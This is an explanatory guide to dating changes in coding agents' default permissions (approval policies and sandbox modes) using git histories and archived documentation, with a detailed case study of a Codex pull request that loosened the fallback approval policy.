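# Reconstructing the history of AI agents' default permissions from code repositories and archived documentation

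## What is a default permission, and which date is being sought?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to work on software. A person types a request, such as "fix the failing test", and the model replies with actions for the program to carry out on that person's computer. It may read or change files, fetch something from the internet, or run commands in the shell, the text interface through which programmers operate a machine. The results go back to the model, which picks the next action, and the loop runs until the task is finished or someone stops it. OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code all work this way, as do the open-source agents Cline and OpenHands. (CLI stands for command-line interface.)

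A default permission is what an agent may do without asking when the user hasn't configured any permissions. Each of these products ships with defaults because an agent's shell commands can do damage, such as deleting a folder. Vendors change their defaults often and do not always announce it, so finding out what an agent could do by default a year ago usually means checking the code, the published packages and old copies of the documentation.

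### Approval policy and sandbox mode

A default permission consists of two separate controls. The approval policy decides when the agent must stop and ask a person, or a reviewer that stands in for one. The sandbox mode sets the technical limit on what the agent's commands can read, write or reach over the network. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, this limit also covers any program the agent starts, such as a package manager or a test runner.

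Suppose an agent working in a project folder tries to add a line to a settings file in the user's home folder, outside the project. Under the usual local defaults described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox enforced by the operating system lets commands write only inside the workspace (the current folder and temporary directories), so it blocks this write. Under the approval policy, Codex then prompts the user, and the write goes ahead if the user agrees. The outcome would be different under other settings.

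| Where commands may write | When the agent must ask | What happens to the file outside the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace only | When it needs to cross the limit | The user sees a prompt, and a yes lets the write through |
| Workspace only | Never | The write fails and the user sees no prompt |
| Anywhere | Never | The write succeeds and the user sees no prompt |
| Anywhere | Before any command outside a trusted set | The user sees a prompt because of the command, wherever the file lies |

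The two "never" rows involve the same number of prompts, but in only one of them does the home folder stay unchanged. A finding that an agent "stopped asking" in some version is therefore incomplete without the sandbox mode.

Other vendors make the same distinction. Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permission modes separates whether Claude asks for permission from what an action can reach once it runs. Google's *Core concepts* describes a policy engine that allows an action, requires confirmation or blocks it, and treats sandboxing as a separate, optional feature. With the sandbox off, the confirmation prompt may be the only safeguard that keeps a shell command from reaching the home folder.

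The reviewer can be a person or a model. OpenAI sends approval requests to the user by default, but a setting routes eligible requests to a reviewer agent. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Replacing the reviewer counts as a change of approval policy even if the same actions need review.

### Declared and effective defaults

The declared default is the value given as the default in the code, the documentation or the settings schema (the machine-readable list of settings and their permitted values). The effective default is the value a new user gets, which depends on the version, platform, plan, folder trust and any remote setting.

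Declared defaults can contradict each other within one vendor's documentation. In the summer of 2026, Google's *Gemini CLI settings (/settings command)* listed the folder-trust feature as on by default, while Google's *Trusted Folders* described it as off by default. At most one of these can match what a new user gets in any one version. The setting affects permissions because, when it is on, Gemini CLI prompts before every tool it runs in an untrusted folder, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance everywhere else. In some agents, the default depends on trust state, meaning whether the user has marked a folder as trusted, but in others trust state has no effect.

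"The default of Claude Code" and "the default of Codex" are therefore incomplete without at least a version and an operating system. According to Anthropic, the first Claude Code version that could start in auto mode by default was 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux, and 2.1.233 on native Windows. In the versions in between, the default could differ by operating system even when the version number was the same. Until version 2.1.283, it also depended on the subscription plan.

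The default also depends on the product surface, the form in which someone runs the agent. From version 2.1.302, a one-off scripted run of Claude Code with no mode set starts in Manual mode, which requires approval for most edits and commands, whereas an interactive terminal session normally starts in auto mode. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has network access while it installs a project's dependencies and loses it by default when the agent starts work; the local version starts without it. Codex also recommends a looser preset in folders under version control than in others, and it may stay read-only until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic can switch auto mode off from its own servers, without a release to mark the change, and new sessions then start in Manual mode.

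A complete statement of a default permission is long. For example, in a given version of Codex CLI, on macOS, in a trusted folder under version control, in an interactive session with no settings file, the agent may edit files and run commands in the workspace without asking, and its commands have no network access.

### Why people want these histories

One reason to reconstruct this history is to test the claim that vendors are giving agents more freedom. Defaults are good evidence of what vendors choose for users who don't change the settings. They are weaker evidence of how people actually run agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, even though users have to select that mode themselves.

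Incidents are another reason to reconstruct the history of defaults. GeekWire recounted a *Financial Times* report, which cited four people, about a 13-hour interruption to a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The report connected the interruption with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning a set of access rights. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action", and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. A history of Kiro's defaults could be used to check whether the version in use that December requested authorization by default, but not whether the engineer had changed the setting or what the role allowed.

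Two versions of the same agent can have opposite defaults. According to a Gemini CLI advisory that Miggo reproduces, earlier versions automatically trusted the folder when loading configuration in headless runs (runs with nobody at the keyboard), and an update made this stricter. An investigator who applied the newer rule to an older incident would describe a safeguard that did not yet exist.

Vendors' summaries also need checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) says that under the default permissions "every file write and bash command asks for approval". Anthropic's later documentation exempts read-only commands from approval in Manual mode. Either the March sentence was a simplification or the behaviour changed afterwards, and only the code or package from March can show which.

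For all these purposes it helps to sort changes into four kinds.

- **Looser.** The agent may do more without asking, or its commands can reach more.
- **Stricter.** The agent must ask about more, or its commands can reach less. Before version 2.1.302 some scripted Claude Code runs could start in auto mode; afterwards they start in Manual, where calls that need approval fail unless the user has arranged for it beforehand.
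- **Renamed only.** The words change and the permissions do not. Claude Code's Manual mode has the value `default` in settings files, and the program accepts `manual` as an alias. Someone comparing an old page with a new one could easily take two names for two modes.
- **Same name, new behaviour.** Claude Code's auto mode kept its name when version 2.1.257 began to block requests for a cloud machine's own credentials. A search for changes to the setting's name or value would miss this entirely.

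A "looser" default lets the agent do more without asking the user, whether or not that is more dangerous. Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that people approve prompts by habit. In its study, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. This is a vendor's own study, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so it may understate how carefully people guard code they care about. Even if the figures hold in ordinary use, replacing human approval with the classifier still loosens the default. One release can also loosen the approval policy and tighten the sandbox, and a history should record these as two changes.

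### Git and web archives

Most of the evidence is in git, the program most software projects use to keep their history. A repository contains a project's files and their history, and a commit is one point in that history. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* explains that a commit records an author and a message, and points to a snapshot of the project's files and to its parents, the commits directly before it. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, so any change to a commit produces a different identifier. A researcher can open an old commit and read the default as it stood at that point.

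Git's glossary defines a branch as a line of development. Projects usually keep accepted work on one main branch, often named `main` or `master`, and developers try things out on side branches. A new default on a side branch may never reach a user.

A merge brings the contents of one branch into another. Git often records the merge as a separate commit whose parents are the latest commits on both branches. If the receiving branch has no new commits since the other branch split from it, Git can instead move it forward without creating a merge commit, which is called a "fast-forward". A developer may write a change in January and merge it in March.

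A tag is a name for a particular commit and, unlike a branch, doesn't move as developers add commits. Projects commonly use a tag such as `v1.8` to mark the commit from which they build a release, so the tag links the version number to the exact state of the code.

A diff compares two states of the files and shows which lines were removed and which were added. Git stores the states and computes the differences on request, so a researcher can compare neighbouring commits or commits a year apart. In the easiest case, a changed default appears as one removed line, `approval = "ask"`, and one added line, `approval = "auto"`.

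For documentation that exists only on a website, the equivalent is a capture, which is a copy of a web page stored in an archive with the time it was taken. The technical term is "memento", which *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, 2013) defines as a resource that holds a prior state of another. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine puts the time into the address of each capture as fourteen digits, from the year down to the second. In the example from Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*, 20000229123340 means 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40. This is when the crawler (the program that collects pages) visited, and the text may have been on the page for an hour or a year by then. Captures can be missing because the crawler never found the page or the site blocked it. Owners can also have their sites excluded, as Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine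 General Information* notes. The timestamp is worth checking after every click, since the Wayback Machine fills gaps with the nearest capture it has, and sometimes with the live page.

### Four dates and an interval

A change to a default permission has at least four dates. The code date is when the change entered the repository's main branch. The release date is when the vendor first published a version containing it. The rollout date is when it took effect for a given group of users, so one change can have several rollout dates. The documentation date is when the vendor first documented it.

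In a hypothetical example, the makers of an agent called Quill change two defaults in one spring. They first let it run commands in the project without asking, and later, after a security scare, they cut off its network access.

| | Commands run without asking | Network access off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code date | 3 March | 12 May |
| Documentation date | 10 March | 16 June |
| Release date | 24 March | 19 May |
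| Rollout date | 7 April (free plan), 21 April (team plan) | 5 May (everyone) |

For the first change, Quill's developers updated the documentation as soon as the code was in. The next scheduled release came two weeks later, and even then they used a remote switch to turn on the new behaviour for one plan at a time. For the second change, they were in a hurry, so they used a remote switch to change the default in installed copies first. They wrote the new value into the code a week later and updated the documentation in June.

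The choice of date greatly affects how long a default appears to have lasted. For four weeks, from 7 April to 5 May, Quill ran commands on the free plan without asking for permission and with network access open. A history based on documentation dates would give that period as fourteen weeks.

Which date to look for depends on the question. The code date is the one to use for questions about what the developers decided, and the documentation date is the one for questions about what the vendor had told its users. To investigate an incident, the investigator needs the installed version and the rollout date for the affected user's group, since a new default can reach groups at different times. On 7 August 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a change of default that would start on 14 August for some plans and later for others.

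Often the evidence gives only a dating interval, the span between the last evidence of the old default and the first evidence of the new one. If an archive holds captures of Quill's documentation from 2 March, with the old text, and from 19 March, with the new, the documentation date lies within those 17 days. Another capture from 12 March with the new text would cut the interval to ten days. Neither interval bounds the rollout date, which in this case fell weeks later. The interval also rests on the assumption that the default changed only once. If the makers had switched it to the new value, back to the old one, and then to the new one again between two captures, the archive would show a single change.

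## How is a changed default found in a git history?

The code date of a change belongs to a particular commit, so dating a changed default begins with finding that commit. Commit messages are a poor guide, because a developer can change a default in the middle of work on something else. It is safer to start from the code and work backwards:

1. Find the code that chooses a value when the user has set none.
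2. List every other place in the program that can supply or replace that value.
3. Trace each place back to the commits that changed it.
4. Read the whole diff of each of those commits, including files that look unrelated.
5. Find the earliest tag whose history contains the commit.

Finding a changed default requires a full clone, which is a local copy of the repository with all its history and tags. A "shallow" clone leaves out older commits, so the oldest commit present appears to have created every file it contains, and a search will wrongly identify it as the source of every default in those files.

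Codex pull request #1929 is a good test of the procedure. (A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before it enters the main branch.) Gabriel Peal of OpenAI co-authored it under the title *[config] Onboarding flow with persistence*, with a one-sentence summary about upgrading the onboarding flow and saving user settings. One line of the diff also changed Codex's default approval policy. The diff described here comes from a mirror of OpenAI's GitHub repository. Anyone can check the mirror against a clone from GitHub by looking up commit `bc28b87c7b`.

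### The code that resolves the setting

The best place to start is the name that users type, in this case the setting `approval_policy`. The command `git grep` lists every line containing that name, and Git's online book explains that it can search any version in the repository, not only the one on disk. Most matches just pass the value from one part of the program to another. The relevant match is the code that combines the possible sources of the value.

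AGCodex, a third-party fork (an independently developed copy) of Codex, contains this code in full in *config.rs*. The program uses the value from a command-line flag if there is one. Otherwise it checks the active profile (a named group of settings), then the user's settings file, `config.toml`. If none of these sets a value, it uses `AskForApproval::default`. The same four steps appear among the lines that OpenAI's pull request #3341 later removed, so they came from Codex itself. Pull request #1929 did not change them, so they applied both before and after it.

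The last step refers to `AskForApproval`, an enum (a type with a fixed list of permitted values) defined in another file, instead of stating a value. This version of Codex is written in Rust, where a programmer can set an enum's default by writing the attribute `#[default]` above one item in the list. Someone who searched only the settings code would therefore miss the default value.

The sandbox mode has its own fallback chain, from the flag to `config.toml` to a separate default. A user who sets only one of the two controls therefore still gets the built-in default for the other.

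A resolver from one year may not show how settings were resolved the next. In 2026, OpenAI's *Config basics* listed six levels of settings, with the built-in defaults last, and noted that organisations can forbid certain values on machines they manage.

### Other places where a default can sit

| Place | Example in Codex | Why a search can miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enum attribute | `#[default]` above one item in `AskForApproval` | The changed line doesn't contain the name of the policy |
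| Settings schema | `approval_policy: Option<AskForApproval>` | The field is empty unless the user fills it, so the default is elsewhere |
| Command-line parser | `default_value_t = false` on the flag `--skip-git-repo-check` | It applies only to people who start the program that way |
| Fallback branch | The policy for a folder that the user has trusted | It can replace the resolved value after the settings have loaded |
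| Onboarding screen | The answer already highlighted when the screen opens | It is in the interface code, far from the settings |
| Definition of a mode | The folders that `workspace-write` includes | The name of the mode stays the same |

The settings schema can be misleading in Codex. The comment above the `approval_policy` field in *config.rs* calls it the default approval policy for commands, but the user may choose this default. The schema is a better starting point in agents where it lists a literal default for each setting, although other code can still override those defaults.

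The easiest way to find overrides is to search for assignments, such as `approval_policy =`. The code that #3341 edited contains an override right after the fallback chain. If the `ApproveAll` feature switch is on, Codex sets the policy to `on-request`, whatever the user chose.

A mode's definition can change while its name stays the same, so it needs its own search. OpenAI's commit list for the Codex settings documentation includes two such changes to `workspace-write` within a week. On 1 August 2025, pull request #1765 tightened the mode by making a project's `.git` folder read-only on macOS, even where the agent could otherwise write, and left Linux for a later change. On 7 August, #1919 loosened it by adding `/tmp` to the folders it makes writable by default. A third change, #1904, also on 7 August, let the agent's commands inherit all of the user's environment variables by default instead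 of a core set. This affected neither the approval policy nor the sandbox mode, but it may matter to someone studying what an agent could read, because environment variables often hold passwords and access keys.

Policies and settings are also renamed. The policy `untrusted` was called `unless-allow-listed` until #1378 in June 2025, and the setting `sandbox_mode` was called `mode`, in a section called `[sandbox]`, until #1476 in July. A search for either current name goes back only to the renaming, so the researcher has to read that diff to find the earlier name and search for it.

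The history of a default may also continue in another file. OpenAI's pull request #677, "feat: load defaults into Config and introduce ConfigOverrides", changed the function that starts a session so that it takes a whole configuration instead of separate arguments for the approval policy and sandbox policy. To find the defaults from before that commit, one has to look at the code that called the function.

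### What the git commands detect

The two content searches, `-S` and `-G`, are easy to confuse. `git log -S` takes a string and lists the commits that changed the number of times it occurs in a file. In a correction to the manual, *gitdiffcore doc* (2010), git's maintainer Junio Hamano wrote that the option was designed to find commits where the string was entirely absent either before or after the change, and later came to compare counts. He told a user in *git log -S or -G* (2018) that it "just counts the number of occurrences", which is more efficient than computing a diff. `-S` is therefore good for finding when a setting first appeared or when someone deleted it, but it misses a line that moves within one file.

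`git log -G` takes a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) and lists the commits whose diffs add or remove a line matching it. A commit that edits another part of a matching line still counts, because the diff shows the old line as a deletion and the new one as an addition. The message of the Git commit that introduced `-G` describes this as the difference from `-S`. `-G` also returns more irrelevant commits, since changing a line's indentation is enough to produce a match.

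`-G` reads its argument as a regular expression, in which square brackets mean "any one of these characters". The pattern `#[default]` therefore matches a hash sign followed by a single letter such as `d` or `e`, not the text `#[default]`. To find that text, the search has to be `-G'#\[default\]'`, with a backslash before each bracket. `-S` reads its argument as plain text by default, so it needs no backslashes.

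`git log -L` follows a range of lines and prints each change to it. This is often the best choice for an enum, because the range covers the whole list of values and any attributes above them. Git's *line range options* specifies that the range must exist in the version where the search starts. If someone has since deleted the function that held a default, a search from today's version fails, and the researcher must start from an older tag. `-L` follows a file through renames but, according to a note in Git's commit history, omits the commit that renamed the file if the contents stayed identical.

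`git blame` labels each line of a file with the commit that last changed it, so it quickly dates a default that nobody has edited since. According to Git's manual, it gives no information about deleted or replaced lines. When a default moves from one value to another, the old value's line shows no sign of the change, and a later reformatting can replace the relevant commit with a newer one. The usual remedy is to run `git blame` again on the parent of the reported commit, and repeat. The `-M` and `-C` options look for lines that were moved or copied from elsewhere. They help when whole blocks of code have moved, but with a marker like `#[default]`, the move is the change being dated, so it is better to leave them off.

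`git log --follow` continues a file's history past a rename but, according to Git's manual, works on only one file at a time. It is less helpful when text moves between files that continue to exist. OpenAI split the Codex settings documentation out of a README (a project's introductory page) on 29 May 2025 and reorganised the documentation into a `docs` folder on 27 August. The history of the old file, `codex-rs/config.md`, has almost nothing after August, and wording from before the May split is in the README's history.

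Unlike these methods, `git bisect` tests the program's behaviour, regardless of where the default is written. The researcher names one commit with the old behaviour and one with the new, and git picks a commit about halfway between. The researcher tests it and reports the result, and git keeps halving the remaining range until it finds a commit where the behaviour changed. A thousand commits take about ten tests, which `git bisect run` can do with a script. Bisecting can find a default that nobody thought to search for, but old commits may no longer build, and a default that depends on a remote switch will show its current value at every commit. If the developers changed the default, reverted it and changed it again, the search finds only one of those changes and misses the others.

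To catch a change to the built-in approval default, the test must start from empty settings. The existing tests in *config.rs* check the order of precedence, but each loads a settings file with `approval_policy = "untrusted"`, so they would pass whatever the default was. A change to the sandbox default would make them fail, because they set no sandbox mode and expect read-only.

The last step uses `git tag --contains`, which lists every tag that has a given commit in its history. Sorting the list by date puts the earliest of these tags first. The command compares commit identifiers rather than their contents, so if the developers copied the change onto a separate release branch as a new commit, the list will omit the release made from that branch.

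### Finding pull request #1929

With the surrounding lines left out, the change to the approval default looks like this:

```
-    #[default]
     UnlessTrusted,
     ...
+    #[default]
     OnRequest,
```

`UnlessTrusted` is the code's name for the policy that users write as `untrusted`. Under it, Codex runs a command without asking only if the command is on a list of known safe commands and only reads files. "Trusted" here refers to commands, not to folder trust. `OnRequest`, or `on-request`, lets the model decide when to ask.

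Peal and his co-author changed 13 files, adding 435 lines and deleting 190. One `#[default]` line was among the additions and another among the deletions. We can infer from the diff and each command's documented behaviour whether a search finds them.

| Search | Lists #1929? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `git log --grep=approval` | No | The title and summary don't contain the word |
| `git log -- codex-rs/config.md` | No | The pull request left that documentation file unchanged |
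| `git log -S'#[default]'` | No | The file has as many `#[default]` lines after the change as before |
| `git log -G'#[default]'` | No | The unescaped brackets turn the search into one for something else |
| `git log -G'#\[default\]'` | Yes | The diff has one matching deletion and one matching addition |
| `git log -S'OnRequest'` | Yes | The word is new in the interface code |
| `git log -S'OnRequest'`, limited to the enum's file | No | The word was already there, and only the marker above it is new |
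| `git log -L` on the enum | Yes | Both lines are inside the range |

The search for `OnRequest` across the whole repository works only because the same pull request happens to use the policy elsewhere too. A more reliable search uses `-S` with two lines together, `#[default]` and the `OnRequest` line directly after it. Git's manual recommends `-S` for following an exact block of code, and a block can span two lines. This pair of lines did not exist before the commit and existed once after it, so the search finds the move if the indentation is right.

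A wider search of the commit messages would have found a clue to the change, but not the change itself. An earlier pull request, OpenAI's *First pass at a TUI onboarding*, ends with a list of next steps, including using the new screens to "configure default approval/sandbox modes". The TUI, or text user interface, is the interactive version of Codex in a terminal. The team had therefore announced that onboarding would set permissions, but not that the fallback for everyone else would change too.

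GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, which gives an earliest date for #1929. The pull request before it, #1928, corrects #1919, which entered the main branch shortly after midnight, California time, on 7 August 2025, so #1929 cannot be older than that. A full clone will give the commit's own dates, although git can record misleading ones.

### What the change did

Before #1929, a user who had not changed any settings got the same permissions in every folder. According to OpenAI's README from that period, which survives in a fork on GitHub, these defaults were `untrusted` with a read-only sandbox, and commands the user approved ran outside the sandbox. Outside a git repository, Codex first showed a warning and asked whether to continue, but the answer did not affect permissions.

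The pull request replaced that warning with a screen about trust, and added a function called `determine_repo_trust_state` to decide who sees it. The function works through these cases in order:

1. If the user has passed a flag for the approval policy or the sandbox mode, Codex skips the screen.
2. If the active profile sets an approval policy, Codex skips the screen.
3. If `config.toml` sets either of the two, Codex skips the screen.
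4. If the user has already trusted the folder, Codex skips the screen and sets `on-request` with `workspace-write`.
5. In all other cases, Codex shows the screen.

If the user chooses to trust the folder, Codex saves the choice in `config.toml` and applies the same two values as in case 4. If the user declines, Codex saves nothing, the session continues with the permissions already loaded, and the screen appears again at the next start.

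The permissions already loaded are the built-in defaults, and this is where the moved `#[default]` takes effect.

| What the user had done | Before #1929 | After #1929 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set nothing, trusted the folder | `untrusted`, read-only (there was no trust setting yet) | `on-request`, `workspace-write` |
| Set nothing, declined to trust the folder | `untrusted`, read-only | `on-request`, read-only |
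| Set only a sandbox mode | `untrusted`, the user's sandbox mode | `on-request`, the user's sandbox mode |
| Set only an approval policy | The user's policy, read-only | No change |
| Set both | The user's values | No change |

The first row shows the announced change. In a version-controlled folder, the screen opened with "Yes, allow Codex to work in this folder without asking for approval" already highlighted, so a new user who pressed Enter without changing the selection got the looser permissions. In other folders, the stricter answer was highlighted. A new user's effective default therefore depended on which answer the interface code highlighted, as well as on the enum.

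Users who declined had chosen an answer that said they would approve "edits and commands". After the change, edits still needed approval, because the sandbox stayed read-only and the agent could not write without asking to leave it. But the model could now run some commands in the sandbox without a prompt, such as an unfamiliar script that only read files, which Codex would previously have asked about. The sandbox also blocked network access, which limited the harm such a script could do.

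The default loosened most for people who had set a sandbox mode but no approval policy. Before the update, someone with `sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"` in `config.toml` got a prompt before every command outside the safe list. After it, the agent could edit the project and run commands in it without approval, and the user saw no trust screen because the sandbox setting skipped it. With `danger-full-access`, the mode that turns the sandbox off, the prompts had been the only barrier, and they now appeared only when the model triggered them. The code shows that this group's default changed without any on-screen notice. It is unclear how many people used these combinations or whether the developers had them in mind.

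All of this comes from reading the code. Running the releases from just before and after the change would test it directly. This is fairly easy with Codex because the variable `CODEX_HOME` sets the location of its settings folder, so pointing it to an empty folder reproduces the state of a new user.

Other parts of the diff only look like changes in permissions. In non-interactive runs, the error message for a folder outside git used to begin "Not inside a Git repo" and now begins "Not inside a trusted directory", but the condition that triggers it is still a check for a git repository. A researcher who compared only the messages would wrongly conclude that these runs had started to depend on folder trust.

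Pull request #3341 deleted `determine_repo_trust_state` and moved the rule for trusted folders from where #1929 had put it into the settings code, so `git log -L` cannot follow that function from a current version. A `git log -S` search for `AskForApproval::default` limited to the settings file also misses this commit, because the commit removes and adds that text once each. The move also changed a default. Each control now looked up folder trust separately, so a user who had trusted a folder and set only an approval policy got `workspace-write` instead of read-only. The summary of #3341 describes a fix for users whose `workspace-write` options Codex had been ignoring, and gives no indication of this change.

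### The tag and the release note

The last step for #1929 is to run `git tag --contains bc28b87c7b` in a full clone, which lists the tags that contain the commit. Codex has tags like `rust-v0.15.0`, but it also tags test versions, such as `rust-v0.31.0-alpha.1`, so the earliest tag listed may not be a version that ordinary users installed. A tag also doesn't establish that the vendor published a package from it.

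In the release note for version 0.15.0, as copied by NewReleases (a service that tracks software releases), OpenAI announced a new default model, a new `on-request` option, and an onboarding flow that applies `workspace-write` and `on-request` when users mark a folder as trusted. #1929 created that flow, so 0.15.0 almost certainly contains the commit. If so, `on-request` became the fallback policy in the same release that introduced it as an option.

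The note is accurate about trusted folders, the first row of the table above, but it does not cover the second and third rows. A reader would reasonably assume that people who declined to trust a folder, or who had their own sandbox setting, kept the old approval policy. The note does help classify the change, because in it OpenAI described `on-request` as a balance between `on-failure` and `never`. Both of those let the agent run a command before asking anyone, whereas `untrusted` allows this only for commands on the safe list. By OpenAI's own ordering, the new fallback, `on-request`, was therefore looser than the old one, `untrusted`.

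Comparing old and new documentation would have revealed part of this. OpenAI's later README, also preserved in a fork, describes two levels of autonomy: read/write for version-controlled folders and read-only for others. Comparing it with the earlier README shows that the defaults had changed and gives a date range to search. The comparison would not have revealed the case of users who had set only a sandbox mode.

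## What can a git history hide or misdate?

The commit that changed a default does not always show when the change happened. A commit's dates come from the computer that created it, and anyone with enough access can rewrite a repository's history, leaving no sign of the old version in a new clone. Bird, Rigby and colleagues warned researchers about several of these problems in *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (2009), and later studies measured how often some occur.

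### Author dates, committer dates and wrong clocks

Every commit has two dates. The author date is when someone first made the change or, in projects where developers send changes by email, when they sent the email, according to *The Sound of Silence* (2020). The committer date is when someone created the commit in its current form. The two are usually the same, but some operations, such as rebasing, replace a commit with a new one that keeps the author date and gets a new committer date. Rebasing re-applies a series of commits on top of a different version of the code.

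Neither date is necessarily the code date. Suppose a developer of Quill, the hypothetical agent from earlier, changes a default on 20 February, and the change enters the main branch on 3 March.

| How the change enters the main branch | Author date | Committer date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge commit | 20 February | 20 February (the merge commit itself has 3 March) |
| Fast-forward | 20 February | 20 February |
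| Rebase on 1 March, then fast-forward | 20 February | 1 March |
| Squash merge on GitHub | 3 March | 3 March |

By default, `git log` shows only the author date, so a reader who relies on it would date the change more than a week early in the first three cases. The option `--format=fuller` shows both dates. For a merge commit, the date to use is that of the merge. A fast-forward leaves no merge commit to consult, and as Bird and colleagues point out, a commit does not record the branch it was created on.

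A wrong clock can falsify both of a commit's dates. Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2022), in *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data*, looked for impossible dates in about 54 million commits from GitHub and the older hosting site SourceForge. In their three GitHub datasets, about 28,500 of 39.7 million commits, or 0.07%, were dated earlier than a parent commit. The median gap was about 3 hours in Kotlin projects, 8 hours in Java and 11 hours in Python. They tentatively attribute these gaps to wrong time zones. In one case, a commit made on GitHub's website at 5:56 pm had a parent dated 6:39 pm, probably because the developer made the parent on a computer with the wrong time.

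Only about 1% of the faulty commits were in projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). This is a share of all faulty commits, so it doesn't show how often commits in popular projects are faulty. Even the Python project scrapy, with over 41,000 stars, had 17 faulty commits. The test also misses any wrong date that makes a commit appear later than its parents. Some false dates are deliberate. The history of the Go programming language begins with a commit dated 1972, which *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) takes to be a tribute to an early program by Brian Kernighan.

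Wrong clocks on developers' computers are probably a small risk for Codex. OpenAI tells contributors in its READMEs that a maintainer will "squash-and-merge" their work. When a maintainer does this on GitHub's website, GitHub's servers create the commit and set its date, so the developer's clock has no effect. When only the order of two changes matters, Flint and colleagues suggest ignoring dates and following the links from each commit to its parents.

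GH Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub, provides an independent check on a repository's history. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (Mockus, 2026) reports that the log's entry for each push (an upload of commits to a branch) gives the time, the branch and, since 2015, the identifiers of the branch's latest commit before and after the push. The log can therefore show when a commit reached the main branch, even after a fast-forward. It has gaps of hours or even months, so a missing entry doesn't prove that no push happened.

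### Squash merges

A squash merge combines all the commits of a pull request into one new commit on the main branch. This makes the code date easy to read but removes the steps that led to the change. For example, the single commit for pull request #1929 doesn't show whether the developers moved the `#[default]` marker in their first draft or after a reviewer's comment. Knowing this could help determine whether they had thought about users who had set only a sandbox mode.

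Researchers can read the pull request itself to recover the commits that a squash merge combined. GitHub keeps them under a name such as `pull/1929/head`, which git can fetch even if the developer has deleted the branch. The pull request page usually has the review discussion too. The earliest drafts may still be missing, because developers often rewrite these branches before merging. If a developer changed a default and changed it back within one pull request, the squash merge hides both changes, but no version built from the main branch had the temporary value.

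GitHub's label for the outcome of a pull request isn't fully reliable either. *An in-depth study of the promises and perils of mining GitHub*, by Kalliamvakou, Gousios and colleagues, found that many merged pull requests are not marked as merged, according to Flint and colleagues. A maintainer can, for example, copy the change into the main branch by hand and close the request. It is worth searching the main branch for the lines a closed pull request would have changed before treating it as rejected.

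### Force-pushes

A force-push replaces the end of a branch, removing from the branch's history any commits that were only in the old version. An ordinary push can only add commits to the end.

Suppose Quill's main branch ends at commit A. A developer pushes commit B, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and two hours later force-pushes to replace B with commit C, which lacks that change. A new clone contains only A and C, so the default appears never to have changed, although anyone who built Quill from the main branch in those two hours got the looser version. A release tag on B would preserve it unless the developers deleted the tag.

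Mockus looked for this pattern in GH Archive. In the example, the log would show a push that ended at B and then a push that started from A, and this mismatch reveals the force-push. Of 78 million repositories, 25.47% had at least one force-push. Of 1.1 billion commits in the log, only 6.47% had been dropped by a force-push and were also missing from World of Code, a research archive that keeps every commit it collects. Mockus concludes that most force-pushes replace only the last few commits. The figures cover every branch of every kind of project, including drafts that nobody else used.

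*Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) examined 111 million repositories that Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, had visited at least twice. It looked for commits that were present in one stored copy and missing from the next, and found some in 1.22 million repositories (1.10%). This is far below Mockus's 25%, partly because the archive cannot detect commits that were pushed and then removed between two visits. GH Archive's log includes those pushes.

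Altered histories were more common in popular repositories. They appeared in 0.3% of repositories with at most one star and 3.3% of those with 1,000 or more. Both rates may be too low. The study counts 676,252 altered repositories in the lowest group. If that were 0.3% of the group, the group would contain about 225 million repositories, twice as many as the study examined in total.

Which branches people rewrite matters more for dating defaults. Among repositories with at least 100 stars, 56% of the alterations were in pull request branches and 1.8% in main branches. Rewriting the main branch of a busy project is disruptive. Each commit's identifier depends on its parents, so changing an old commit changes the identifier of every later one, and developers with existing copies run into trouble the next time they update. A vendor could hardly remove an old default from a widely used repository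 without someone noticing, but people might miss a force-push that replaced a commit from the same morning.

Popular projects do sometimes rewrite their git history. Rapaport and colleagues found 76 repositories with over 1,000 stars in which a rewrite of the main branch had affected a licence file. Their data ends in August 2024, before OpenAI released Codex CLI, so it gives a base rate for projects of this kind but no information about Codex itself. Vendors can also have good reasons to rewrite history, such as removing a password that someone committed by mistake.

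### Code developed in private

A vendor may develop an agent in an internal repository and copy the changes to the public one from time to time. Several weeks of work can then arrive in one commit, with a message about synchronisation and no explanation of any default. The commit's dates may be those of the internal work or of the export, depending on the tool used to copy the changes.

Flint and colleagues found traces of MOE ("Make Open Easy"), a Google tool for syncing internal and public repositories, 465 times among commits with out-of-order dates. They suspect the public repositories received outside contributions first and older internal changes later. This is evidence that such tools can put commit dates out of order, but it does not show that any coding agent's developers use them.

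If a vendor's first public commit contains a finished program, `git blame` dates every default in it to that day, however old the default is. Mockus notes that GH Archive logs only public activity, so it contains no trace of a history rewrite that happened before a repository became public.

Outsiders usually can't recover the internal dates. Researchers can instead use the time of the public push as the code date and treat it as the latest possible date for the vendor's decision. If a commit is very large or comes from an automated account, it is worth also checking the published packages, since the vendor may have released a version before publishing its source.

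### Moved, translated and split code

Git does not record moves or renames, so its tools infer them by comparing file contents. If a developer moves a file and edits most of it in the same commit, the tools can miss the move, and the file's history appears to begin on that day. Researchers can check which files that commit deleted. If one had a similar purpose, its history probably contains the earlier defaults.

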